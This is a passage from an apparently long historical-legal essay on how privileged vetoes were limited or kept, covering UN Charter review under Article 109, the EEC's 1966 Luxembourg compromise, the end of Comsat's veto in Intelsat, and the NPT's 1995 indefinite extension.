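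Meanwhile the UN amended the Charter without a conference, through Article 108. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, the United States and Britain abstained, and China was the only permanent member to vote in favour. But all five ratified the change, which took effect on 31 August 1965. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to none. Sharei, in *Reviving Article 109*, a 2026 article for the legal site Lawfare, treats the episode as the best evidence that a permanent member's early opposition need not last. UN membership had more than doubled by then, and Sharei argues that the Soviet Union did not want to stand alone against nearly everyone else.

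The case shows that sustained pressure can bring the permanent members to ratify something they did not vote for. It is weaker evidence that pressure could change the veto, because the four new seats went to elected members. This reduced the permanent members' share of the votes, but each kept the right it valued most, which was to block the Council alone. The case is also slight evidence that a conference was unnecessary, since the Assembly had created all this pressure with an ordinary amendment.

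### Does the 1955 decision still stand?

Sharei makes the legal argument that the UN approved a conference in 1955 and has only failed to set a date. That year the Assembly and the Council each decided, by the majorities that Article 109(3) required, that a conference would take place. Neither has withdrawn its decision, and in 1967 the Assembly kept the committee when it could have abolished it. The argument is stronger because the sponsors insisted on the word "shall" and the Assembly voted down an attempt to remove the decision.

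Opponents can answer, as Holmbäck did at the time, that Article 109(3) was a special rule for the tenth session and has no further use. Article 109(1) allows a conference "at a date and place to be fixed" by two-thirds of the Assembly, so fixing the date required that majority. Deciding on a conference in 1955 and choosing its date later by a simple majority would circumvent that rule. Holmbäck also asked what members had gained by deciding early if they still needed two-thirds to choose the date.

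The 1955 debate did not settle this. Menon assumed that a majority vote in the Assembly would decide whether the time was right, which supports Sharei's side. But he said so while warning against the resolution, and its sponsors never explained what majority would be needed to set the date, which made the resolution easier to pass.

The Council's voting numbers also matter to the dispute, because the 1960s amendment to Article 109(1) left the seven-vote requirement in Article 109(3) unchanged. If paragraph 3 still governed a conference, less than half of today's Council could approve one. The members are unlikely to have wanted such a rule for future use. According to the UN's note on the amendments, paragraph 3 kept its original wording because the Assembly and the Council had acted upon it in 1955. Sharei can cite this as UN recognition of the 1955 decision, while opponents can argue that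 the paragraph has already served its purpose.

The 1955 resolution had enough votes to meet the thresholds in Article 109(1), so the decision did not rest on a bare majority. The UN had sixty members that November, so two-thirds was 40, and the resolution received 43 votes. It also received nine votes in the Security Council, where seven were required. But it did not name a date and place, as Article 109(1) requires, and the lack of a date is the weakness in Sharei's case. The most defensible reading is probably that the decision in principle survives, since nobody repealed it, but that the members need the Article 109(1) majorities to convene the conference.

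The dispute is over whether 97 or 129 of the Assembly's 193 members must vote to call the conference. The lower threshold would not help reformers much because, as Denmark's delegate pointed out in 1955, amendments need two-thirds in any case. A conference called by 97 states against determined opposition would begin with a dispute over its own legality, and any change to the Charter would still need 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members.

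### The campaign since 2024

The present campaign for a conference mostly takes the harder route, which requires two-thirds of the Assembly and nine Council votes. Civil society groups started the UN Charter Reform Coalition in Nairobi in May 2024 with a five-to-ten-year plan, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*. They also support reviewing the Charter at regular intervals. The coalition took the name Article 109 and officially launched during the Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025). The Minderoo Foundation, another of its funders, has pledged A$1.7 million. Minderoo's announcement described Article 109 of the Charter as never invoked, which overlooks the two votes of 1955.

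Governments have shown more interest in a review conference than at any time since the committee lapsed. *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), by the political scientist Justin Haner, reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the use of Article 109 in September 2025 and that Romania called for it at the Assembly in mid-2026. Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged that a conference be held. This is a considerable change for India, which abstained in 1955 because the resolution made a conference obligatory. Kyrgyzstan's president has told diplomats to prepare possible amendments. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, called for a conference in June 2026 in the hope that it would "rebalance power".

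This is still far short of 129 votes. Haner also cites 148 countries that called for UN reform at the 2025 session, but some of them may prefer to enlarge the Council by an ordinary amendment, as UN members did in the 1960s, rather than reopen the whole Charter.

The usual objection among people who otherwise favour reform is that a review could make the Charter worse, because governments hostile to its human rights provisions could try to weaken them. Advocates reply that the amendment rules guard against this. Devex's *The UN Charter turns 79 today. It's time for an upgrade* argues that a harmful change would need wide support among members and the consent of all five permanent members. In an interview for CIVICUS, *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), Heba Aly, the Coalition's director, says the Coalition's analysis of Assembly votes found that attempts to roll back norms on climate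 change, gender and human rights had failed to win a two-thirds majority.

The rule that protects the Charter's human rights provisions also protects the veto, which makes the veto harder to limit. Past votes on separate resolutions are also an imperfect guide to a conference where states could trade concessions across the whole Charter. The Belgian fear in 1955 was of a failed conference, which could damage the UN even if no bad amendment passed. Aly answers that doing nothing is also dangerous, since the UN could collapse or powerful states could build a new order without the rest.

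The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better methods of negotiation could open a realistic path to a conference despite rivalry among the powers. Good preparation might well prevent the acrimonious breakdown that Belgium feared, but all five permanent members of the Security Council would still have to ratify any change to the Charter.

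In *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Jordan Ryan accepts that the prospects for amendment may be bleak but still argues for a conference. Ryan says it would give the wider membership a formal place to set out the changes it wants and put the five permanent members under public pressure to respond. In 1955, American officials also thought a review would be useful even if it changed nothing, but for a different reason: it would give a clearer view of what the Charter allowed and what states would accept.

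Pressure of this kind already exists on a smaller scale. France and Mexico have proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, which would require no Charter amendment and leave the right intact. By May 2026, 118 states supported the proposal, according to Sharei, but France was the only permanent member that had committed to it.

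## Two vetoes with end dates: the European Community in 1966 and Intelsat in 1973

Unlike the UN Charter, the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community in 1958, set a date for a veto to end. The Community's six members (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) took their main decisions in a Council of ministers, and for the first eight years many of those decisions had to be unanimous. Each member therefore had a veto over them, which all six had agreed to lose on the same day. Because they all had the same veto, it was not a privilege in the sense used here.

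From 1 January 1966 the Council could decide on farm policy, foreign trade and several other subjects by weighted majority. France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. France's partners had 13 between them, so France could no longer stop such a proposal alone. The Council could postpone the change only by a unanimous vote, so the veto would lapse if the members did nothing.

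France began to boycott the Council at the end of June 1965, six months before the voting rule was due to change. The immediate quarrel was over how to pay for the common farm policy, and over the Commission's proposals to strengthen itself and the European Parliament. In September President de Gaulle attacked majority voting as well. The boycott could not stop the change, which took effect on schedule, but the other five members did not want a Community without France.

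The six settled the dispute at Luxembourg in January 1966. They agreed that when a majority could decide but a member had very important interests at stake, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The others did not accept this, and the six recorded their disagreement. The treaty's text did not change, but for most of the next two decades governments usually avoided voting, even on minor matters.

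In May 1982 the Council outvoted Britain on farm prices, although Britain claimed a very important interest. Majority voting became normal only in the later 1980s. The Single European Act, in force from July 1987, extended it to most single-market legislation, and the Council changed its procedure that year so that a majority of members could demand a vote. These changes came more than twenty years after the date the Treaty of Rome had set for majority voting.

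An automatic clause had removed the legal right to a veto, but France got most of it back in practice because it could paralyse the Community by staying away. The other five members chose not to test whether France was bluffing. It may have been, since its farmers gained a great deal from the Community and de Gaulle had been forced into a runoff in the presidential election of December 1965.

The satellite organisation Intelsat is the model for a recent proposal for an AI body. Its interim rules gave the United States a veto until the members agreed on new rules. No clause ended the veto automatically, but the United States still gave it up, three years behind schedule.

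### How the votes worked from 1964

In August 1964 governments opened for signature an agreement to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The members would own the satellites jointly, and each would pay a fixed percentage of the cost, called its quota. Each government either signed a second, operational agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to do so. The United States named the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company set up under a 1962 Act of Congress. Comsat also managed the system, under the direction of a committee of the larger members.

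Votes on that committee equaled quotas. The annex to the agreement lists nineteen prospective members and gives Comsat 61 percent. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each, and no other member had as much as 4 percent. Negotiators had based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968, according to papers the United States Delegation prepared for the later conference on permanent rules.

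The committee was supposed to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough, and Comsat had a majority by itself. But for fourteen kinds of decision, a proposal needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest voter's by at least 12.5. These covered most of the important matters, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, the charges for using the system, large contracts, launches, quotas for new members and Comsat's pay as manager.

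When Comsat held 61 votes, a decision on the list needed 61 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes. All the other members together had 39, so Comsat could block any of these decisions. To pass one, it needed partners with at least 12.5 votes, such as Britain and France, which together had 14.5.

By the same sum, the United States had a veto as long as Comsat's quota stayed above 43.75 percent. If the largest voter has *s* percent, the others have 100 − *s*, which is less than the threshold of *s* + 12.5 whenever *s* is above 43.75.

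The 12.5-point rule gave the Europeans some protection too. They had 30.5 votes at the start, and if all of them opposed a plan, Comsat could get only 8.5 votes from other members (3.75 from Canada, 2.75 from Australia and 2 from Japan), four short of what it needed. But for decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the agreement reduced the margin to 8.5 after sixty days without a decision, so Comsat and its three non-European partners could then go ahead. The reduced margin exactly equals those partners' combined votes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

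New members would reduce everyone's quota in proportion, so Comsat's share was bound to shrink. But Article XII capped the combined original quotas of all later members at 17 percent. The founders would therefore keep at least 83 percent between them, and Comsat at least 50.63 percent (61 × 0.83), well above 43.75 percent however many members joined.

The cap also left Comsat with just over half the votes. If newcomers could have taken 19 percent, Comsat's quota might have fallen to 49.4 percent, and it would have lost the power to settle unlisted matters alone. The unlisted matters that were important to other countries included whether a particular ground station could use the satellites and how much capacity each station would get.

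Other rules made the veto harder to bypass. A quorum required the members present to hold at least 8.5 votes more than the largest voter, so the committee could not meet without Comsat. Nor could it recommend a change to the operational agreement without Comsat, because such recommendations were on the list of fourteen. The agreement between governments had no amendment clause.

Richard Colino, who worked on the 1964 negotiations for the US government before he joined Comsat, said that the government wanted the veto too, so that it could take decisions quickly and get a global system built. His account is in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985), part of an oral history of Comsat.

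### A timetable with no penalty for missing it

What the other members had in return was the word "interim" in the title, and a timetable in Article IX for replacing the agreement:

1. The committee would report on permanent rules within a year of the first global system coming into operation, and no later than 1 January 1969.
2. The US government would convene a conference within three months of the report.
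3. The parties would try to have the new rules in force by 1 January 1970.

Under Article XV, the interim agreement would remain in effect until its replacement entered into force, even if the replacement was late. Comsat would therefore keep its votes, its veto and its job as manager for as long as the members failed to agree.

Article IX did not guarantee that any of this would change, since it required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent as well as replacing them with a new organisation that had a general conference and an international staff. It did require that the permanent rules give all parties an opportunity to contribute to general policy. This suggested some sort of assembly, because a member with a quota below 1.5 percent had no seat on the committee unless it combined with others.

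The committee's report was not among the fourteen protected decisions, so on a strict reading Comsat could have adopted any recommendations it liked by its own majority. This probably explains why Article IX required the report to represent "all shades of opinion". The committee complied by grading views according to their support, from unanimous down to a mere proposal, and left the governments to choose among them.

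The clause was much firmer than Article 109 of the UN Charter in one respect, because the Intelsat conference was compulsory and had a convener and a deadline. But Article IX did not say how many members had to accept the new rules. An official working on the American position considered this gap in a November 1968 paper, now among the papers of the United States Delegation. He thought unanimity was unlikely because a single dissenter could block it. He recommended that two-thirds of the parties be enough, but admitted that a dissenter could argue it had never agreed to be bound by a majority.

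The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, within the time allowed. The permanent agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, long after the last scheduled date, and until then Comsat's veto continued under Article XV.

### What the United States offered before the talks

The United States had begun to propose changes in October 1967, when it was under no legal pressure to concede anything. Its paper for the committee called Intelsat a success and proposed keeping the basic design. Quotas would follow each member's actual use of the satellites and be recalculated every year. All members would meet annually in an assembly. No member could cast more than 50 percent of the votes on the governing body, and substantive decisions would need two-thirds of all votes.

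This would have ended Comsat's power to decide alone but not its power to block. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes has a veto, and a member with half is well above that threshold. The cap would have slightly raised the number of votes Comsat needed from others to pass its own proposals, from 12.5 to 16.7.

A full American draft of February 1969 kept the same voting rules. Both amending the new agreement and bringing it into force would require acceptance by two-thirds of the governments, representing 80 percent of the investment. A government representing more than a fifth of the investment could therefore have blocked either.

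Comsat would remain manager, on a renewable contract. The members could in theory choose another manager, but only if the governing body recommended one, and Comsat could block that recommendation. When a contract ran out, the governing body had to either renew it or recommend a replacement. The same kind of renewable time limit had kept the Mixed Courts in Egypt open for six decades.

The draft would also have forbidden members from setting up or using any other satellite system for international public telecommunications. Without this rule, dissatisfied members could have built their own system.

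Notes in the American draft cite the relevant passages of the committee's report and their grades. Weighted voting had the support of a substantial majority, but the two passages cited for keeping Comsat as manager had the lowest grades on the scale. Even before the conference met, officials in Washington evidently expected trouble on this point. The background papers listed for the delegation's position on the manager include a draft from the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, dated 31 January 1969 and entitled "Manager - Fall Back Position".

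### Who wanted a deadline?

At the start, the United States pushed for a quick conference and the Europeans resisted, even though the default favoured the United States and so gave it more reason to delay. The United States proposed to finish on 21 March 1969, after about four weeks. The sixteen governments of the European Conference on Satellite Communications replied, in a note that the Netherlands delivered in January, that a deadline was unwise. They wanted several rounds of talks and decisions by consensus instead of votes. They pointed out that the interim arrangements had no expiry date, so there was time to produce something that would last.

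Although the United States had a veto in the committee, its delegation opposed giving members one in the conference. The delegation agreed to seek consensus but insisted on a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Otherwise, it objected in its paper, the rules would allow "one or a few members to block the conclusion" of the new arrangements.

Both positions make sense given who would be voting. Each government had one vote at the conference, whatever its quota, and Intelsat by then had nearly seventy members. Many had no satellite industry and wanted cheap telephone circuits, which the American system was providing. The Europeans had reason to fear that the United States could win a two-thirds majority for something close to its own draft, and the United States promised in its note not to force anything through. For the Europeans, another year or two of Comsat's veto was less dangerous than a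 permanent agreement on American terms.

### Twenty-seven months

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 and also became chairman of the conference, described the talks in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Leonard Marks, an earlier head of the delegation, had hoped to finish in a single meeting. President Nixon expected Marks's successor, William Scranton, to finish by the end of 1969, but the talks lasted until May 1971.

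Washburn recalled that the main dispute was over how far an organisation that Comsat had run would become international. France was the most difficult partner throughout. The breakthrough, which Washburn dated to May 1970, came when the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a package of solutions to several problems and the conference adopted it. Other points stayed open until a "mini-package" settled them in the spring of 1971.

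Japan and Australia proposed the compromise. Under the 1964 rules, they were two of the three countries whose votes could have helped Comsat to overrule Europe. They belonged to neither side, and had reason to want an organisation in which both the United States and the European group would stay.

The resulting text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The main changes can be set beside the interim rules and the American draft:

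| | Interim rules, 1964 | American draft, February 1969 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes one member can cast | Its whole quota (61 percent for Comsat at first) | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Support for an important decision | Largest vote plus 12.5 | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Can Comsat block alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
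| Manager | Comsat | Comsat, on renewable contracts | Comsat for six years, under an international head from the end of 1976 |
| Amending the treaty | No clause | Two-thirds of governments with 80 percent of shares | Two-thirds of governments with two-thirds of shares, or 85 percent of governments |

The United States also gave up the ban on rival systems. Members planning a separate system for international public traffic had to consult the new Assembly of Parties, in which each government had one vote. The Assembly would judge whether the plan was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". But its findings were only recommendations, a point that took weeks to negotiate, according to Seavey's interview with Washburn. Europe could therefore go ahead with a regional satellite even if the Assembly disapproved.

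The United States also made a less conspicuous concession, on legal personality. Until 1973 Intelsat was a joint venture that relied on Comsat to sign contracts and hold property for it. In the committee's report, a substantial majority had recommended that the permanent organisation be able to do both in its own name. The Americans left this out of their draft, partly because Comsat feared the tax consequences. But a State Department memorandum from before the conference conceded that the European argument was "not unfounded" if Intelsat was ever to manage itself. The permanent agreement gave Intelsat legal personality, without which replacing Comsat would have been much harder.

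### Could 40 percent still block?

Under the permanent agreement, a Board of Governors ran the system. Each governor represented a member or a group of members and had votes based on how much those members used the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the agreement distributed any excess equally among the others. If Comsat's traffic entitled it to 50 percent on a board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would gain about half a percentage point, a large increase for a governor with only one or two percent.

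The Board could make a substantive decision in two ways. The first required the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes. Comsat's 40 percent was enough to block the first way, because the other governors together held only 60 percent.

The second route required the agreement of all governors but three, however few votes those agreeing had. On a board of 20 that meant 17, so a decision could pass even if Comsat and up to two others objected. If three others joined Comsat, only 16 governors remained and the decision failed on both routes.

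The United States therefore lost its veto in the sense used here, because it could no longer block a decision alone. But it could still block one with any three other governors, whatever their size, because Comsat already held more than a third of the votes. On a board of twenty or more, it would rarely have been hard to find three, and each would have known that its support was useful. Other coalitions of four or more governors could also block, but only if they held more than a third of the votes between them, which was much harder without Comsat.

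Even that depended on traffic. Once Comsat's share fell to a third or less, it would need allies with votes as well as seats. Under the interim rules, its quota could never have fallen that low.

The amendment clause broke more sharply with the past. After a two-thirds vote in the Assembly, an amendment could enter into force if two-thirds of the governments ratified it and they represented two-thirds of the investment. A member with more than a third of the shares could prevent this. But ratification by 85 percent of the governments was enough regardless of their shares, and the amendment would then bind every member that had not withdrawn, including those that had refused to ratify it. Intelsat had 79 members when the talks ended, so 68 of them could have changed the treaty over American opposition.

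The United States still had to consent to the first step. Under Article XX, the permanent agreement needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the interim agreement, together holding two-thirds of the old quotas. Comsat held more than half of those quotas, so the other parties could not reach the threshold without the United States.

Article XX also barred the agreement from taking effect later than eighteen months after it opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It had to have enough ratifications at least sixty days before that deadline, and it got them on 14 December 1972, with eight days to spare. If a few governments had been slower, the new agreement would have failed under its own terms and the interim rules would have continued, including Comsat's veto.

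### The end of Comsat's management

Unlike its voting rules, the agreement's provisions on management had a fixed end date. Comsat would provide technical and operational management under a contract that ended in February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force. The text did not provide for renewal.

The drafters also planned the handover in stages. A Secretary General took over legal and administrative work at once, but had no authority to supervise Comsat. Within one year, the Board had to start a study of permanent management, with reports from at least three consultants from different parts of the world. It had to deliver its recommendations within four years, and the Assembly had to decide on the structure within five. A Director General would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract. Comsat's right to the contract would still expire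 if the members missed any of these deadlines.

Washburn remembered Comsat's prospects after that date as somewhat better than they were under the treaty. According to his corrected transcript, Intelsat would then contract work out to Comsat "to the maximum extent practicable". That phrase is in Article XI of the agreement, but there it applies to contracting with "one or more competent entities", which could be of various nationalities. Comsat could compete for the work and had obvious advantages, but the treaty did not reserve any of the work for it.

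### Why the holder gave way

Article XV allowed the United States to keep its veto indefinitely by refusing to agree. Washburn mainly credits Comsat's far-sighted managers for the fact that it did not. Membership was growing quickly, from 69 countries at the start of the talks to 79 at the end, and the managers saw that such a large organisation could not remain an American one.

The position papers partly support this explanation. The United States offered to cap its vote and tie quotas to use sixteen months before the conference, so someone in Washington had accepted that the interim rules could not continue. But in February 1969 the delegation still wanted a voting rule that preserved the veto, an amendment rule that protected it, and Comsat as manager "for the foreseeable future". The United States gave up all three during the negotiation, but only after others persuaded it to, so foresight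 cannot fully explain these concessions.

Washburn's second explanation was that Comsat's share would fall "in any case", because traffic was growing faster in the rest of the world than in the United States. This is legally wrong, because quotas under the interim agreement did not follow traffic, and the 17 percent cap would have kept Comsat's share above half permanently. Its share would fall with its share of traffic only if the members adopted quotas based on use, which the United States had proposed.

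A better version of the argument rests on money. A member's quota set its share of the costs as well as its share of the votes. The interim agreement assumed that the satellites would cost $200 million, of which Comsat's 61 percent was $122 million. No member had to contribute once the total passed $200 million, but others could take up a share that one declined, and their quotas would rise. All the members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed $300 million. To keep its votes in a growing system, Comsat would have had to go on paying for more than half of it while using less and less of it. Quotas based on use would spare Comsat that expense and bring in more capital from members whose traffic was growing. This is an inference from the financial clauses, but it fits the American proposal of 1967 better than generosity does.

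The other members also had some power to make the default less attractive. Any of them could leave on three months' notice after settling what it owed, and a system without the main European countries would have been worth much less to Comsat, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end. The Europeans' threat to build their own system was not very strong in 1969, since they still depended on American rockets to launch this kind of satellite. But it was credible enough for the United States to want a treaty ban on separate systems. The United States could get a ban, or even the weaker duty to consult, only by agreement, because the interim rules gave it a veto over Intelsat's decisions but no control over what members did outside Intelsat.

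By then the veto had also achieved much of its purpose, which Colino told Seavey was to let the government move fast with the global system. Satellites covered all three major oceans by the middle of 1969. After that, delays in the committee would have done the United States less harm, and it had more to gain from keeping the other members content to stay.

The United States also received concessions in return for what it gave up. The headquarters stayed in Washington. Voting on the Board remained weighted, whereas many organisations give each state one vote. Intelsat had to buy from the bidder with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, which suited American manufacturers. The new agreement dropped the interim agreement's requirement that Comsat spread contracts among members in rough proportion to their quotas when bids were comparable. Comsat also got six more years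 as manager. In the terms of the invented example above, the United States was a holder that accepted a narrower right in return for compensation, under a clause that would have let it keep the full one.

Another reason, specific to this case, is that the United States held the privilege but Comsat, a private company, had the most to lose. Comsat representatives sat on the US delegation and argued hard, but the State Department led it. When the two could not agree, the question went to a senior State Department official or, on one occasion, to the White House. Colino recalled that senior officials viewed the company's interests with detachment as early as 1964. They let Comsat insist on sole management because the issue was not vital to foreign policy, and predicted that the company would lose more later than if it had accepted a small international secretariat. Colino then had to defend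 Comsat's position in the later negotiation, and thought the prediction had come true.

He may remember the government too kindly, since he was working for it when the prediction was made. But Washburn, who was on the government's side in 1971, similarly thought that James McCormack, Comsat's chairman when the talks began, took the outcome almost as a personal defeat. The officials who made the concessions had no such attachment to Comsat's job, and could trade it for an organisation that other countries would want to remain in. A permanent member of the Security Council holds its veto directly rather than through a company.

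## The NPT's 25-year term and the decision to make it permanent, 1965 to 1995

Unlike Intelsat's interim rules, the NPT had a fixed term. But the term covered the whole treaty, including the promises of the states without nuclear weapons, so those states could not let the nuclear powers' privilege expire without losing the rest of the treaty.

The treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its parties into two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons but must not pass them on or help others make them. All other parties promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI that all parties will negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. George Bunn, a former American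 negotiator, points out in *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995* that the treaty's review conferences support this promise. But Article VI has no deadline, while the ban on acquiring weapons applies to a state from the day it joins.

### Who wanted an end date, and for what

The United States and the Soviet Union each put forward a draft in 1965 and agreed on a common text in August 1967. Under all of these drafts, the treaty would have lasted indefinitely. The two powers would keep their arsenals in any case, and a treaty with no end date would bind everyone else permanently.

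Several of the states that would be bound by the treaty objected to an indefinite term. Switzerland argued in November 1967 that states without nuclear weapons could not accept "tying their hands indefinitely" without firm guarantees of disarmament (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, *A subtle call to greatness*, 2025). An end date would give these states something to bargain with later.

Italy and West Germany were also thinking of their own defence. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), they worried that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the option of a multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet whose members would share control of its nuclear missiles. The drafters had these two countries particularly in mind when they wrote the extension clause and the withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

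The time limit therefore began mainly as protection for states accepting an obligation, and was never meant to disarm the nuclear-weapon states on a particular day. If the treaty had lapsed in 1995, those states would have kept their warheads, and their privilege would have ended only because other states were now free to build their own. When the capitulations in Egypt expired, by contrast, the foreign powers lost their courts.

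### Article X(2) closely read

The superpowers' compromise was Article X(2), which requires a conference 25 years after the treaty takes effect to decide whether the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the parties makes this decision.

The conference was compulsory, unlike the one in Article 109 of the UN Charter, but the parties met to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, makes this point in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). The option closest to termination was a single short extension, which would probably have been the last because Article X(2) provides for only one such conference. The plural "periods" in the article also allowed a series of extensions, but the text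 did not specify whether the parties would have to vote again between one period and the next.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's pre-conference report, *NPT Extension Conference Workshop*, noted that an extension needed the votes of a majority of all parties, not just those attending. An absent state therefore counted against every option. Only 84 of the 140 parties had come to the 1990 review conference. With the same attendance in 1995, the required majority of 71 would have been 85 percent of the states attending.

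By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, so an extension needed 90 votes. Each nuclear-weapon state had one vote and no veto, and no parliament had to ratify the result. A majority could therefore shorten the nuclear-weapon states' privilege without their consent, but only by shortening the whole treaty.

Article X(2) sets no default outcome if no option wins 90 votes at the conference. Thomas Graham, a lawyer who later ran the American campaign for extension, argued in 1989 that the treaty would then continue indefinitely until the parties agreed otherwise. Other specialists warned that a "hung conference" would cast doubt on whether the treaty still applied. The text names no expiry date, which supports Graham's view, but the words "extended" and "additional" suggest that the first period would otherwise end.

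Graham's reading suited the nuclear-weapon states because it made the extension clause almost a review clause. Craig and colleagues point out that a state that wanted fixed periods would gain nothing from deadlock and would annoy the United States. The conference never had to test this reading.

Under Article VIII, the nuclear-weapon states' privilege cannot be limited by amendment unless all of them agree. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. It takes effect only after a majority has ratified it, again including all of those states, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. A country such as Italy can therefore also block an amendment while it has a seat on the board. In the preface to his book, Dhanapala calls the procedure "seemingly impossible".

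A majority in 1995 could thus decide how long the treaty would last, but could not add a binding deadline for disarmament or take away any country's status as a nuclear-weapon state. Its only legal leverage was the power to limit the length of a treaty that most of its members also wanted to keep.

### Filling the hall

The United States had reason to worry about attendance and votes. The 1980 and 1990 review conferences had ended without an agreed declaration, in 1990 because of a dispute over a nuclear test ban. American officials believed that most of the states absent in 1990 would support them if they came. They proposed moving the 1995 conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions, and the preparatory committee agreed in May 1993. They also encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote. The US Department of Energy, which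 maintains the American nuclear arsenal, paid for Palau's representative to fly in.

Support was still uncertain in September 1994, when barely half of the parties attended a preparatory meeting. The low turnout alarmed Western diplomats, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), the record of a discussion of the extension between former negotiators and academics. *The Politics of NPT Extension*, an assessment from October 1994, considered a consensus for indefinite extension unlikely but a simple majority achievable, particularly if the United States and its allies kept up high-level diplomacy.

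In January 1995 Canada also found that indefinite extension lacked majority support and was gaining supporters too slowly. It listed 74 states to lobby, of which 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against and 27 leaned in favour. These figures come from *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995). Tariq Rauf had been on the Canadian delegation, and Rebecca Johnson had followed the conference for a disarmament group.

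The nuclear-weapon states also made concessions in advance. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years. On 6 April 1995 France and Britain withdrew their proposal to exempt safety tests from the ban, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Five days later the Security Council adopted a resolution on assurances for states without nuclear weapons, but it did not provide the binding guarantee that many of them wanted.

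### Three proposals

The conference opened on 17 April 1995 with 175 states attending, and 116 of them gave statements in the opening debate. By the Acronym Institute's count, 78 supported indefinite extension, 12 fewer than the required majority. Only 35 of the 78 called for it to be unconditional. Seven Arab states opposed indefinite extension unless every country, including Israel, joined the treaty.

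By the deadline on 5 May, the conference had three proposals:

| Proposal | How long the treaty would last | What came with it | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Indefinitely | Nothing | 103 at the deadline, 111 by 11 May |
| Mexico | Indefinitely | Calls for disarmament measures and stronger reviews | Mexico alone |
| Indonesia and others | Successive periods of 25 years | Specific objectives for each review conference | 11 at the deadline, 14 by 11 May |

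Under the Indonesian plan, the parties would meet at the end of each period, and a new period would begin automatically unless a majority voted against it. This default strongly favoured continuing the treaty. Malaysia, one of the sponsors, said the plan would have "in effect provided indefinite extension" while keeping a legal basis for judging the nuclear-weapon states' performance. A majority could still have ended the treaty when a period expired, first in 2020, without the nuclear-weapon states' consent.

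Two of the three proposals, including Mexico's, would have made the treaty permanent. Mexico also wanted the conference to call for measures including a test ban, an end to the production of material for nuclear weapons, and better security assurances. Dhanapala thought Mexico's text appealed to many states that had sponsored Canada's.

Canada's proposal was a single sentence drafted by Britain. The Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, had suggested in March that supporters find a way to show their numbers before a vote. Canada opened a list of sponsors on 19 April. It had 65 names by 1 May and reached 90, the legal majority, on 4 May. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were among the countries reluctant to sign early, because they feared a quick majority would cut short the talks on disarmament and reviews.

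### The ballot nobody held

The parties had not agreed before the conference whether to vote in secret. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, wanted a secret ballot because it worried about pressure on its members. The Western and East European groups wanted each state to vote by name. The secretariat prepared for both kinds of ballot. The parties did agree to vote on all the proposals at once and, if none had a majority, to drop the least popular and vote again.

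Even some states ready to support indefinite extension wanted a secret ballot, to assert their independence. But Canada's list of sponsors made secrecy less useful, because a government that had publicly sponsored indefinite extension could not easily vote against it later.

Malaysia's delegate said after the decision that a secret vote would have produced a different outcome, and Nigeria's said that several other states privately preferred 25-year periods. Even if no other state had supported Canada's proposal, at least 22 of its 111 sponsors would have had to abandon it for it to fall below 90 votes. That is possible, but some of them would have voted for Mexico's text, which also made the treaty permanent. A secret ballot could therefore have produced a better bargain for the states without nuclear weapons, but it was less likely to produce an end date.

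### Friendly persuasion

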